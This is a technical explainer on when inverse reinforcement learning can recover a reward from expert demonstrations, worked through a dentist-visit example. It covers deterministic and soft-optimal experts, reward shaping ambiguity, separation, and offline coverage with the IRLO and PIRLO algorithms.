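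$$r(\text{home}) + \max\{r(\text{healthy}), r(\text{toothache})\} \;\le\; r(\text{visit}) + r(\text{healthy}),$$

and it remains possible if the same inequality holds with min in place of max.

These conditions are easier to read in terms of two differences. Let the cost of a visit be $c = r(\text{home}) - r(\text{visit})$, and let the benefit of health be $b = r(\text{healthy}) - r(\text{toothache})$. For the true reward, $c = 1$ and $b = 3$. A reward

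- fits in the actual environment if $c \le b$;
- is certain to fit if $c \le \min\{0, b\}$;
- remains possible if $c \le \max\{0, b\}$.

The table applies these conditions to the rewards from the previous section, plus one for a person who likes being at home and does not care about health.

| Reward | Cost $c$ | Benefit $b$ | Fits in the actual environment? | Certain to fit? | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
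| True | 1 | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Negated | −1 | −3 | No | No | Yes |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubled | 2 | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shaped | −2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays for the expert's action | −1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likes being at home | 1 | 0 | No | No | No |

Under every reward that is certain to fit, the visit has a cost of zero or less, meaning that it is at least as pleasant as staying home. The true reward is not certain to fit, because staying home might be harmless.

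The exact negation of the true reward, under which a person enjoys the dentist's chair and hates being healthy, remains possible. If staying home were harmless, this person would be healthy at stage 2 either way and would choose the visit, for a total of $1 - 3 = -2$ instead of $0 - 3 = -3$. An observer who knows that staying home causes toothache can rule this reward out, because the person would then stay home to avoid being healthy. An observer with only the appointment records cannot rule it out, because the records don't show what happens when someone stays home.

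If we draw the four rewards independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, half of all draws fit in the actual environment. From the records alone, the observer can confirm that three eighths of all draws fit and rule out another three eighths, which leaves a quarter undecided. In half of the undecided draws, the visit is unpleasant but worth it for the sake of health, as under the true reward. The other half are the negations of those rewards, so in this example, ties aside, whenever the observer cannot tell whether a reward fits, the same is true of its negation.

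The negated reward is consistent with the data whenever the expert takes the action with the lowest immediate reward in every state it visits. The observer can then suppose that each rejected action has the same transitions as the expert's, so that under the negated reward the expert's action has the highest immediate reward and leads to no worse a future. The observer can rule out the negated reward if the data include a choice at the last stage where the expert's action is strictly better than some alternative under the true reward. Negating the reward makes that action strictly worse, and there are no later rewards to compensate.

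### How close is this to copying the expert?

Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the proposition brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioural cloning and its limitations. For example, the toothpaste from the first section changes only what happens to people who stay home. A reward is certain to fit only if the visit remains optimal whatever staying home leads to, even good health. Such a reward therefore cannot predict that the toothpaste will make staying home strictly better than going, and neither can a cloned policy.

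The same holds in larger problems. If a change affects only the results of actions the expert never took in the states it visits, the expert's old policy remains optimal under every reward that is certain to fit. Predicting how people respond to a new alternative was one of the main reasons for recovering a reward instead of copying behaviour.

A reward that is certain to fit can still lead to a different prediction from a clone's when the results of the expert's own action change. For example, a reward of 1 for the visit, 0 for staying home, 3 for health and 0 for toothache is certain to fit. Suppose dentists become so bad that a visit causes toothache, while the toothpaste keeps people at home healthy. The visit now totals 1 and staying home totals 3, so this reward predicts that the person will stop going, whereas a clone would still go. But a reward that gives 1 for the visit and 0 for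 everything else is also certain to fit, and it predicts that the person will keep going. The records give no reason to prefer either prediction.

In the actual environment, the true and shaped rewards in the table differ only by potential shaping, yet only the shaped reward is certain to fit. The shaped reward gives staying home no bonus because staying home leads to toothache. The appointment records don't show this, so an observer who had only those records could not have calculated the shaped reward from the true one.

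Every reward that fits has a shaped version that is certain to fit. If we use each state's value under optimal play as the potential, the shaped reward for each action is the negative of its shortfall. The expert's actions get 0 in the states it visits, and no action in any state gets more than 0. The expert therefore totals 0, and no agent can total more in any environment. For the true dentist reward, shaping gives 0 for the visit, −2 for staying home and 0 for both states at stage 2.

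For every reward that fits, the sub-feasible set therefore contains one that ranks all policies in the actual environment the same way. But it may leave out the version that separates the unpleasantness of the visit from the value of health, and we need that version when the environment changes.

A common remedy for ambiguity in a known environment does not help here. Kim and colleagues describe a standard construction that requires every state-action pair the expert never visits to fall short of the optimum by at least a fixed margin $\delta$. In the known dentist environment, the true reward meets this requirement for any margin up to 2, because staying home falls short by 2. But if we require the margin in every environment consistent with the appointment records, the visit must bring at least $\delta$ more immediate reward than staying home, which leaves the true reward even further from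 qualifying.

### The older definition leaves almost nothing

The result is worse under the 2021 definition of the feasible set, because the data do not include what the expert would do in states it never visits. A reward is certain to be feasible only if it is feasible for every transition model consistent with the data and every policy that agrees with the expert in the visited states.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that, if the data miss at least one state at every stage, only "almost-constant" rewards pass this test. For data from the expert alone, these rewards have the following form, where $k_h$ is a single number for each stage:

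- In an unvisited state, every action gets $k_h$.
- In a visited state after the first stage, the expert's action gets $k_h$ and every other action gets at most $k_h$.
- At the first stage, each possible starting state can have its own number. The expert's action gets that number and every other action gets at most that much.

As far as the observer knows, the expert might take any action in an unvisited state, so every action there has to be optimal. Two actions that lead to the same next state can both be optimal only if their immediate rewards are equal. With equal rewards, two actions that lead to different next states can both be optimal only if those states have equal values. The observer cannot rule out any next state, so all states at the next stage must have the same value. The expert's action in a visited state must then have the same reward as any action in an unvisited state at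 the same stage, and an action the expert rejected cannot have a higher one.

Suppose that, in the dentist example, people could also begin stage 1 with a toothache, but the records contain nobody who did. The 2021 definition covers their choice as well. Such a person might go to the dentist or stay home, and either choice might lead to health or to toothache. A reward is certain to fit this definition only if both choices are optimal in every case, which requires health and toothache to be worth the same. By contrast, the sub-feasible set under the 2024 definition includes rewards that value health.

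This is one reason Lazzati and colleagues changed the definition. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the offline problem at about the same time. According to Lazzati and colleagues, that paper kept the older requirement of optimality in every state, so its method cannot recover its target exactly from data with partial coverage.

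### What the proposition does not imply

The proposition describes the rewards that are certain to fit, but the true reward may not be among them. If the expert is optimal, the true reward belongs to the super-feasible set, which can include rewards that make the expert's action unpleasant. The appointment records therefore do not show that the person enjoys going to the dentist. The observer may have good reasons to believe that the visit is unpleasant and that neglect causes toothache, and those reasons can justify choosing the true reward, but they do not come from the records.

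An observer could also accept less than certainty. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues point out that the proposition no longer applies to some rewards if we accept a small shortfall in the worst environment, but that the possible error is then larger. The true dentist reward has a worst-case shortfall of 1, so a tolerance of 1 admits it. However, scaling a reward down also shrinks its shortfall. The negated reward has a worst-case shortfall of 2, so a tolerance of 1 also admits half of it, which has a shortfall of 1. Tolerance therefore lets the observer consider again that visits may be unpleasant, but it does not establish whether the person values health or hates it.

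The proof also requires that the observer know nothing about the effects of the rejected actions. Step 3 works only because the observer cannot rule out that the rejected action leads to the best next state. If the observer knows where a rejected action leads, and that is somewhere other than where the expert's action leads, then some rewards that are certain to fit give the rejected action a higher immediate reward than the expert's action. Lazzati and colleagues also prove this.

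The researchers used an algorithm called PIRLO to test hand-written rewards on records of ten people driving on a simulated highway. They pooled all ten drivers' records to estimate the effects of actions, then treated each driver in turn as the expert. One reward penalised changing lane, having a car directly in front and having no free lane on the right. PIRLO classed it as possible for six drivers and certain for none, and ruled out its negation for all ten. The only reward it classed as certain for every driver was one for doing what the driver did. The test was rough, since the researchers reduced 25 features of the traffic to 80 states and removed some records that the algorithm could not handle. Still, it shows that real data can rule out a negated reward, and that pooling ten drivers' records was not enough to make a plausible driving reward certain.

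The proposition does not rule out successful imitation, because a learner who wants only to act as the expert does, in the same environment, does not need to know where the rejected actions lead. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a form of cloning that fits the policy by logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the actions the expert took. The number of demonstrations required does not have to grow with the number of stages, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies is not too complex. The analysis covers both deterministic and stochastic experts.

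## Would an expert who sometimes varies reveal the reward?

The person in the dentist example never stays home, so the records do not show what happens after staying home or how much worse it would be. If someone occasionally skipped a visit, the records would include the resulting toothache. The share of skipped visits would also indicate how far apart the two totals are, provided that the person skips less often when going matters more. The records still would not show how unpleasant the visit is.

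### From frequencies to sizes

The usual model of an expert who varies is the soft-optimal policy. The agent maximises its expected total reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. At each stage, the bonus is a positive number $\lambda$, the temperature, times the entropy of the action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\log \pi_h(a \mid s)$. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for this objective is

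$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_h(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(Q_h(s,b)/\lambda\big)}, \qquad V_h(s) = \lambda \log \sum_b \exp\big(Q_h(s,b)/\lambda\big).$$

The Q-value is defined as before, except that values now include future bonuses. Raising the temperature makes the action probabilities more equal. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) notes that as the temperature falls to zero, the policy becomes deterministic if each state has a single best action.

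Taking logarithms of the policy for two actions $a$ and $b$ and subtracting gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_h(a \mid s)}{\pi_h(b \mid s)} = Q_h(s,a) - Q_h(s,b).$$

Unlike a deterministic choice, the frequencies with which a varying expert picks each action show how far apart the Q-values are. Economists call recovering these differences from the frequencies Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Hotz and Miller.

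In the dentist example there is no choice at stage 2, so there is no bonus there, and the Q-values at the start are still 2 for visiting and 0 for staying home. At temperature 1 the person visits with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88 per cent. An observer who sees this frequency computes log-odds of $\log(0.881/0.119) = 2$ and concludes that

$$r(\text{visit}) + r(\text{healthy}) - r(\text{home}) - r(\text{toothache}) = 2.$$

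When the person always went, the observer learned only that the left side of the equation is at least zero. The table applies the equation to the rewards listed earlier.

| Reward | Difference between the totals | Visits at temperature 1 | Fits a person who always goes? | Fits a person who goes 88% of the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| Negated | −2 | 12% | No | No |
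| Constant | 0 | 50% | Yes | No |
| Doubled | 4 | 98% | Yes | No |
| Shaped | 2 | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| Pays for the expert's action | 1 | 73% | Yes | No |

The constant reward, the standard example of ambiguity, no longer fits the demonstrations. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) complains that this example has given the wrong impression that rewards can never be identified.

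The observer can rule out the doubled reward only because they know the temperature. At temperature 2, the doubled reward would also produce visits 88 per cent of the time. An observer who does not know the temperature can therefore learn the differences between Q-values only up to a common scale.

The frequencies also show how the rejected actions rank. Suppose again that the person could try a home remedy, with a shortfall of 1, or stay home, with a shortfall of 2. At temperature 1 they would visit 67 per cent of the time, use the remedy 24 per cent of the time and stay home 9 per cent of the time. If the two shortfalls were swapped, the last two frequencies would be too.

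### The same variation shows the transitions

A soft-optimal agent gives every action a positive probability. Cao and colleagues point out that if the agent can also get from any state to any other, a long enough record contains every state-action pair as often as we like, so the observer can estimate where each action leads. When the process has a fixed number of stages, the observer needs many separate trajectories instead of one long one.

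At temperature 1, the expert has a 95 per cent chance of skipping at least one of 24 appointments. Once toothache has followed enough skipped visits, the observer can rule out that staying home is harmless. The "bitter lesson" of Lazzati and colleagues does not apply here, because it depends on the observer being unable to rule this out.

### One free number per state

Even with the policy and the transitions known exactly, the observer still has to divide each Q-value into immediate reward and future value. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes every way of doing so. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $V$ of the state. There is exactly one reward for which the policy is soft-optimal and $V$ is its value. With a fixed number of stages, that reward is

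$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') + \lambda \log \pi_h(a \mid s),$$

with $V_{H+1} = 0$.

We can prove this by working backwards from the last stage. Suppose that $V_{h+1}$ is the correct value at stage $h+1$. The formula then gives $Q_h(s,a) = V_h(s) + \lambda \log \pi_h(a \mid s)$, and therefore

$$\exp\big(Q_h(s,a)/\lambda\big) = \pi_h(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(V_h(s)/\lambda\big).$$

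The probabilities sum to one, so summing over actions shows that $V_h(s)$ is the soft value, and dividing by that sum gives back the policy. Conversely, any reward with this policy and value must satisfy the formula, because the formula rearranges the definition of the Q-value. In the discounted problem without a last stage, Cao and colleagues need an extra argument to show that the equation for the soft value has only one solution.

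The formula for a deterministic expert differed only in its last term, $-g_h(s,a)$, where the shortfall $g_h(s,a)$ could be any non-negative number for a rejected action. The observed frequencies now determine the last term, and only the values remain free.

Cao and colleagues also give a quick count. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ components. The policy determines only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free. In the earlier problem with ten states and four actions, the observer learns 30 numbers and lacks 10. By contrast, the rewards that fitted a deterministic expert filled all 40 dimensions. In the dentist example, one equation constrains four rewards, which leaves three free numbers, one each for the start, health and toothache.

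These free numbers correspond exactly to the choice of potential in potential shaping. Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by a shaping term.

To show that more data would not solve the problem, Cao and colleagues gave a program the exact policy and transitions for a randomly generated environment with ten states and five actions. The program searched for a reward six times, each time from a random starting point. The rewards it found reproduced the action probabilities with errors on the order of 0.0001, but they did not match the true reward.

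States or actions can be continuous, such as positions on a road or steering angles. For this case, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus any change on a set of state-action pairs that the agent visits with probability zero. In a finite problem, the second kind of change affects only unreachable states, because a soft-optimal agent takes each available action with positive probability.

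### What the free numbers cost

The simplest choice is to set every value to zero. At temperature 1, the reward is then $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the action probability that behavioural cloning estimates. In the dentist example, the reward is −0.13 for the visit, −2.13 for staying home and zero for both health and toothache.

If the value is zero everywhere, the future makes no difference to the choice. Cao and colleagues observe that many popular methods tacitly assume this by making action probabilities proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward, which treats the expert as short-sighted. The resulting reward is always higher for the more frequent action, much like the rewards that were certain to fit a deterministic expert.

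This is good enough for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits. This improves on the deterministic case, where a constant reward fits and makes all policies equal in value.

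The guarantee no longer holds when the transitions change. Suppose the toothpaste becomes available, so that staying home also leads to health. The three rewards below all match the person's present behaviour perfectly.

| Reward | Visit | Stay home | Healthy | Toothache | Visits now | Visits with the toothpaste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 88% | 27% |
| Depends only on the outcome | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
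| Shaped | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

With the toothpaste, the person will be healthy whether or not they go, so the forecast probability that they go is $1/(1+e^{c})$, where $c$ is the cost of a visit. The records show that the benefit of health minus this cost is 2, but they don't determine the cost itself. Any forecast strictly between 0 and 100 per cent therefore fits the records.

### Knowing the reward for one action in each state

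One number per state is missing, so one additional fact per state can supply it. Magnac and Thesmar assume that the observer already knows the reward $k(s)$ of one action $a_s$ in each state $s$. Kang sets out the proof for $k(s) = 0$ and temperature 1. In the discounted problem, it has the following three steps.

1. Hotz–Miller inversion gives the difference between the Q-value of every action and that of $a_s$.

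2. The soft-optimal formula gives $V(s) = Q(s,a_s) - \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$. Writing out the Q-value of the known action turns this into

$$V(s) = k(s) - \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

The only unknown is $V$. This equation has the same form as the equation for the value of an agent who always takes the known action and receives $k(s) - \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$ at each step, so it has exactly one solution.

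3. The values give the Q-value of the known action, step 1 gives all the others, and subtracting the discounted future value from each Q-value leaves the reward.

The second step requires the probability of the known action to stay above some positive number, because otherwise its logarithm has no lower limit.

In the dentist example, the observer would have to know the rewards for staying home, for health and for toothache. With the true values of 0, 3 and 0, the equation gives the correct reward for the visit, $2 - 3 = -1$. Economists often set such rewards to zero by convention. Setting all three to zero here gives 2 for the visit, which is the shaped reward in the table and produces the worst of the three forecasts.

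Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation and not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true when fitting present behaviour, but if the assumption is wrong, a forecast of behaviour under changed transitions can be wrong too, and the error cannot be detected from the records. The assumption is safer where someone has measured the reward independently. In John Rust's 1987 model of a bus company deciding when to replace engines, the known action is replacement, and the price of a new engine is part of the model.

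*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the idea by letting the observer fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state, rather than the reward of one action. A medical researcher might estimate such an average from separate records of how patients fared under standard care. Using an average also helps when the expert rarely takes the known action, since estimates that depend on a single rare action become unstable.

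Other methods use a general preference to choose among the compatible rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty to the likelihood to select one of them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse (mostly zero) or low-rank rewards. In the dentist example, four rewards with a single non-zero entry fit equally well: 2 for the visit, 2 for health, −2 for staying home or −2 for toothache. The true reward has two non-zero entries, so a search for the sparsest reward would miss it.

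### Restricting the form of the reward

An observer can also assume, as Ng and Russell did, that the reward depends only on the state. Any difference in frequency between two actions must then come from where they lead:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \beta \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,b)\big]\,V(s').$$

Unlike a convention about one action, this assumption can be shown to be false. Most problems have more equations than unknown values, and if no values satisfy all the equations, the reward must depend on the action.

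If a solution exists, Cao and colleagues show when it is the only one. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them, depending on the action. When the policy is soft-optimal and each action has one certain outcome, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. When outcomes are random instead, the observer can do so if there are enough actions with sufficiently different effects. Fu and colleagues published a similar result in 2018, but Cao and colleagues found that its conditions on the actions were imprecise and, on some readings, too weak.

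In the dentist example, an observer who assumes that neither action matters in itself arrives at the second reward in the last table and concludes that health is worth 2 more than toothache. In fact, health is worth 3 more and the visit itself is worth −1. The single equation always has a solution, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from the records.

We can also assume that the reward for an action in a given state is the same at every stage. This helps because a soft-optimal agent behaves differently as fewer stages remain, so its recorded choices reflect different mixtures of the same immediate and future rewards. The 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues analyses this case for a known, finite number of stages and actions whose outcomes are certain.

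When each action's outcome is certain, there is a single starting state and the temperature is 1, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The observer can therefore work out every trajectory's total, up to a constant shared by all of them. Each total is a sum of individual rewards, so the observer can solve for every reward only if the agent can follow enough different trajectories.

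Kim and colleagues answer this question with a graph that has a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another wherever the second can follow the first. When the agent can get from any pair to any other and there are enough stages, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if no whole number greater than one divides the length of every cycle in the graph.

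A common divisor is a problem, for example, when the agent has to alternate between two groups of pairs. Adding 1 to every reward in the first group raises the total of every trajectory with the same start and length by the same amount, so behaviour does not change. A single option to stay in place breaks the alternation, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences to build a maze in which the mouse can remain still.

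Cao and colleagues extend this result to random outcomes, again provided that the actions have sufficiently varied effects. It does not help in the dentist example, where the person makes one decision and never returns to the start, so there are only two possible trajectories for four unknown rewards. Cao and colleagues also work out when a second environment or discount factor can supply further equations.

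### As the variation disappears

All these results require every action to have positive probability. If the person never stays home, the formula in Theorem 1 contains the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. When there is more than one action, no finite reward makes a deterministic policy soft-optimal at a positive temperature.

The information is lost gradually as the temperature falls. The table keeps the true reward and changes only the temperature.

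| Temperature | Log-odds of a visit | One skipped visit in about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 appointments |
| 1 | 2 | 8 appointments |
| 0.5 | 4 | 56 appointments |
| 0.2 | 10 | 22,000 appointments |
| 0.1 | 20 | 500 million appointments |

In every row, the temperature times the log-odds is 2, the true difference between the totals. An observer with unlimited data could recover that number at any positive temperature. At temperature zero, the product is zero times infinity, which could be anything. With limited data, the information disappears well before the temperature reaches zero. At temperature 1, a thousand appointments are enough to estimate the difference with a typical error of about 0.1. At temperature 0.1, the chance that a thousand appointments include even one skipped visit is about two in a million.

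Suppose an analyst nevertheless fits a soft-optimal model with temperature 1 to $n$ appointments, all kept, and knows that staying home causes toothache. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two totals, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\Delta) = -n \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big).$$

The log-likelihood rises with $\Delta$ and approaches zero without reaching it. Under the true reward, the model gives each visit a probability of 0.88. Multiplying the reward by 5 raises this probability to 0.99995, and larger multiples raise it further.

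The same thing happens in any finite environment with known transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove an identity that relates the likelihood of an expert's actions to how far the expert falls short of the best reward-plus-entropy total. For a deterministic expert, who earns no entropy bonus, the identity implies that the expected negative log-likelihood of one trajectory's actions under the reward $r$ multiplied by $m$ is

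$$L(m) = \max_{\pi}\Big\{ H(\pi) - \frac{m}{\lambda}\big[J(\pi^E; r) - J(\pi; r)\big] \Big\},$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the expected total entropy of the policy $\pi$. If the expert is optimal under $r$, the square bracket is never negative, so raising $m$ can never worsen the fit. If every policy that behaves differently from the expert has a strictly lower total, $L(m)$ keeps falling towards zero.

This limit is the same for every reward that makes the expert strictly best. The true reward, the shaped reward and the reward for taking the expert's action all fit the demonstrations perfectly in the limit, so comparing their likelihoods cannot identify the true one.

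Statisticians call this problem separation. It arises in logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of measured variables, when some weighted sum perfectly divides the successes from the failures. The classic treatment is Albert and Anderson's *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (1984). According to *Logistic regression models for aggregated data* (2019), they proved that finite best estimates exist when the data have neither complete separation nor a slightly weaker form of it.

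With separated data, standard software produces larger and larger estimates while the log-likelihood flattens out, according to *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021). The program eventually stops and prints a coefficient, which is 15.98 with a standard error of 602.91 in an example from *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026). An analyst who fits a reward to a deterministic expert's demonstrations should expect similar output.

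*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) warns against treating separation as evidence that a probability is exactly zero or one. A thousand kept appointments in a row are compatible with a person who skips up to about three visits in a thousand. At that rate the log-odds of keeping a visit are 5.8, so the observer can be 95 per cent confident that the difference between the totals is at least 5.8 times the temperature. The observer still learns only an inequality, as with a strictly deterministic expert.

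The usual remedy is to add a penalty or a prior that keeps the estimates finite. Penalizing the sum of squared rewards, for instance, gives a single best estimate. In the dentist example, that estimate always assigns the same positive reward to both the visit and health, and the same negative reward to both staying home and toothache. These proportions come from the penalty and from how the four rewards enter the total, so they would be the same whether the person dreaded or enjoyed the visit.

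### Where does the variation come from?

The soft-optimal formula has at least two different justifications. In the one given above, the agent values unpredictability. Economists instead assume that some circumstances are visible only to the agent. They model these as taste shocks, which are random extra rewards for each action that change from one choice to the next. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, the probability of each choice is again proportional to the exponential of its Q-value divided by the temperature.

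Kang proves that the match is exact. When the shocks have mean zero and a scale equal to the temperature, which Kang sets to 1 in the proof, both models satisfy the same equations for Q-values and policies. They therefore produce the same distribution of trajectories, so it is impossible to distinguish them using only records of states and actions.

A third possibility is that the person sometimes makes mistakes. The three accounts lead to different conclusions about whether someone should stop the person from skipping visits. With taste shocks at temperature 1, the person skips when staying home happens to be better that day, and being free to skip raises the expected total from 2 to 2.13. If the person instead values unpredictability, the expected total is also 2.13, counting the bonus for it. If skipped visits are mistakes, the expected total is only 1.76, and making the person always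 go would raise it to 2.

The data cannot in general refute the soft-optimal model either. By Theorem 1, any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, whatever causes the variation. Suppose someone always wants to go, but their car fails to start on 12 per cent of mornings, and the records show only whether they went. Under the model, a difference of 2 in this person's preferences would explain the records, although the 12 per cent measures the car's reliability.

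Pooling people can have the same effect. If 88 per cent of people always go, 12 per cent never do, and the records contain one appointment per person, the pooled frequencies match those of a single soft-optimal person who goes 88 per cent of the time. *TRAIL-IRL* allows for some differences between demonstrators by assuming that each trajectory comes from one of several rewards combined with one of several temperatures.

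An observer who is right that taste shocks cause the variation still needs the correct shock distribution to infer the difference between the totals from how often the expert takes each action. If the difference between the two shocks followed a normal distribution with the same spread as in the Gumbel model, visits 88 per cent of the time would imply a difference between the totals of 2.1 instead of 2. The choice of distribution matters much more for rare actions. At temperature 0.1, one skipped visit in 500 million implies a difference of 2 under the Gumbel model, but only about 1.1 under the normal one.

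## How much must the data show about the actions the expert rejects?

An expert who never misses an appointment leaves no record of what happens after a missed one, but other people's records may include it. Suppose the expert still always goes, but the observer also has a second dataset from people who sometimes stay home. These people don't have to choose well, and the observer doesn't have to know what they want, because the observer uses their records only to learn where each action leads.

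### When a rejected action can be the more pleasant one

Lazzati and colleagues follow their "bitter lesson" with a more hopeful result, Proposition 8.2. Let $a^E$ be the expert's action in a state $s$ that it visits at stage $h$, and let $a$ be an action it rejects there. If the observer knows the transition probabilities of $a$, and they differ from those of $a^E$, then at least one reward that is certain to fit satisfies

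$$r_h(s,a) > r_h(s,a^E).$$

The result also needs a later stage, although the proposition does not mention one, because an action at the last stage has no consequences.

The published proof uses a reward under which $a^E$ leads to a better future than $a$. We can construct such a reward explicitly and check that it fits in every environment consistent with the data.

1. The probabilities of each action sum to one, so if they differ, $a^E$ must lead to some state $x$ more often than $a$ does. Let $\kappa = p_h(x \mid s,a^E) - p_h(x \mid s,a)$, which is positive.
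2. At stage $h+1$, pay 1 in state $x$, whatever the agent does there, and 0 in every other state. Pay nothing after that.
3. In state $s$ at stage $h$, pay $\kappa/2$ for $a$ and 0 for $a^E$.
4. Up to and including stage $h$, pay −2 for every other rejected action in the states the expert visits, and 0 for everything else.

In state $s$, the expert's action has total reward $p_h(x \mid s,a^E)$. The rejected action $a$ has total reward $\kappa/2 + p_h(x \mid s,a)$, which is $\kappa/2$ less. Every other rejected action gives an immediate reward of $-2$, and later rewards add up to less than 2, so its total is negative wherever it leads. The expert's total is never negative. The expert is therefore optimal in every environment the data allow, even though $a$ gives a higher immediate reward than the expert's action.

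Knowing what a rejected action does helps only if it does something different from the expert's action. Otherwise the bitter lesson still applies.

The observer can be certain that a particular reward fits without having records of every rejected action. If nobody has tried an action, the observer has to allow for its best possible consequences. Under the true dentist reward, the best next state is worth 3 and a visit totals 2, so an untried action cannot total more than the visit if its immediate reward is −1 or less. Suppose the person could also pull out the tooth at home, for a reward of −5. Even if this guaranteed good health, it would total only −2. Staying home has an immediate reward of 0 and could total 3, so the observer does need records of that action.

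### What full coverage restores

If people in the second dataset try every action in every reachable state, the sub- and super-feasible sets both equal the feasible set. In the dentist example, the observer can then classify the quarter of all rewards that could not be classified from the appointment records.

Full coverage still does not identify a single reward, because more than one reward fits the expert's behavior even when the environment is known. Better coverage rules out some of the environments the observer has to consider. This shrinks the set of rewards that might fit, but it enlarges the set of rewards that are certain to fit, because those must fit in every remaining environment.

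In the toothpaste forecast, full coverage guarantees that both the true reward and the reward for someone who enjoys the dentist's chair fit the data. The true reward predicts that the person will stop going to the dentist, and the other predicts that they will keep going. The observer can now see that both outcomes are possible, but needs other information to tell which will happen.

### Counting skipped visits

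Few datasets show the effects of an action exactly. Let $q$ be the probability of toothache after staying home. In terms of $q$, a reward fits if

$$r(\text{home}) - r(\text{visit}) \;\le\; q\,\big[r(\text{healthy}) - r(\text{toothache})\big].$$

The left side is the reward lost by making a visit, and the bracket is the reward gained from health. For the true reward, the condition is $1 \le 3q$, so the observer needs to establish that $q$ is at least one third. Negating the reward changes the loss to −1 and the gain to −3, so the negated reward fits only if $q$ is at most one third, which the same evidence about $q$ determines.

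Suppose the second dataset contains $n$ skipped visits, each followed by toothache. If the true probability were $q$, this would happen with probability $q^n$. The observer can reject any $q$ for which $q^n$ is below 0.05, so the 95 per cent lower bound on $q$ is $0.05^{1/n}$. The last column of the table gives the share of rewards that the observer still cannot classify when we draw the four rewards independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.

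| Skips, all followed by toothache | Lower bound on $q$ | True reward certain to fit? | Negation ruled out? | Rewards undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | 25% |
| 1 | 0.050 | No | No | 23% |
| 2 | 0.224 | No | No | 18% |
| 3 | 0.368 | Yes | Yes | 14% |
| 10 | 0.741 | Yes | Yes | 5% |
| 100 | 0.970 | Yes | Yes | 0.5% |

After the third skip, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true reward fits and that its negation is ruled out. If $q$ were just under one third, three skips would all lead to toothache less than one time in 27. A mixed record can also be enough. If four out of five skips led to toothache, the lower bound on $q$ would be 0.343, which is still above one third.

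Under the true reward, the observer needs few skips because the visit is clearly worthwhile. With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 3, the observer would need eight skips, all followed by toothache. With a cost of 2.9 they would need 89, and with a cost of exactly 3 no number would be enough, because the person would be indifferent even if skipping always led to toothache.

The calculation assumes that staying home would affect the expert as it affected the people who skipped. If people tend to skip when their teeth feel fine, their records make staying home look safer than it would be for the expert. More records from the same people would not correct this.

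### Testing rewards with IRLO and PIRLO

Lazzati and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into two algorithms for problems with many states and actions. IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) is the simpler one. It does not list the rewards that fit, since there are infinitely many, but tests any reward that a user proposes:

1. From the expert's records, read off the expert's action in each state and stage that appears there.
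2. From the second dataset, estimate where each action leads by dividing the count of each next state by the number of times people took the action.
3. For the proposed reward, work backwards from the last stage and compute the highest and lowest Q-values that each action could have, allowing untried actions to lead anywhere.
4. In each state the expert visits, compare the expert's action with every alternative. The reward is certain to fit if the expert's Q-value is at least as large as the highest Q-value of each alternative. It is possible if the expert's Q-value is at least as large as the lowest Q-value of each.

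IRLO treats the estimates from step 2 as exact, which makes it overconfident with small samples. After a single skip followed by toothache, it estimates $q$ as 1 and so classes the true dentist reward as certain to fit. If $q$ were really 0.2, a single skip would lead to this mistake one time in five.

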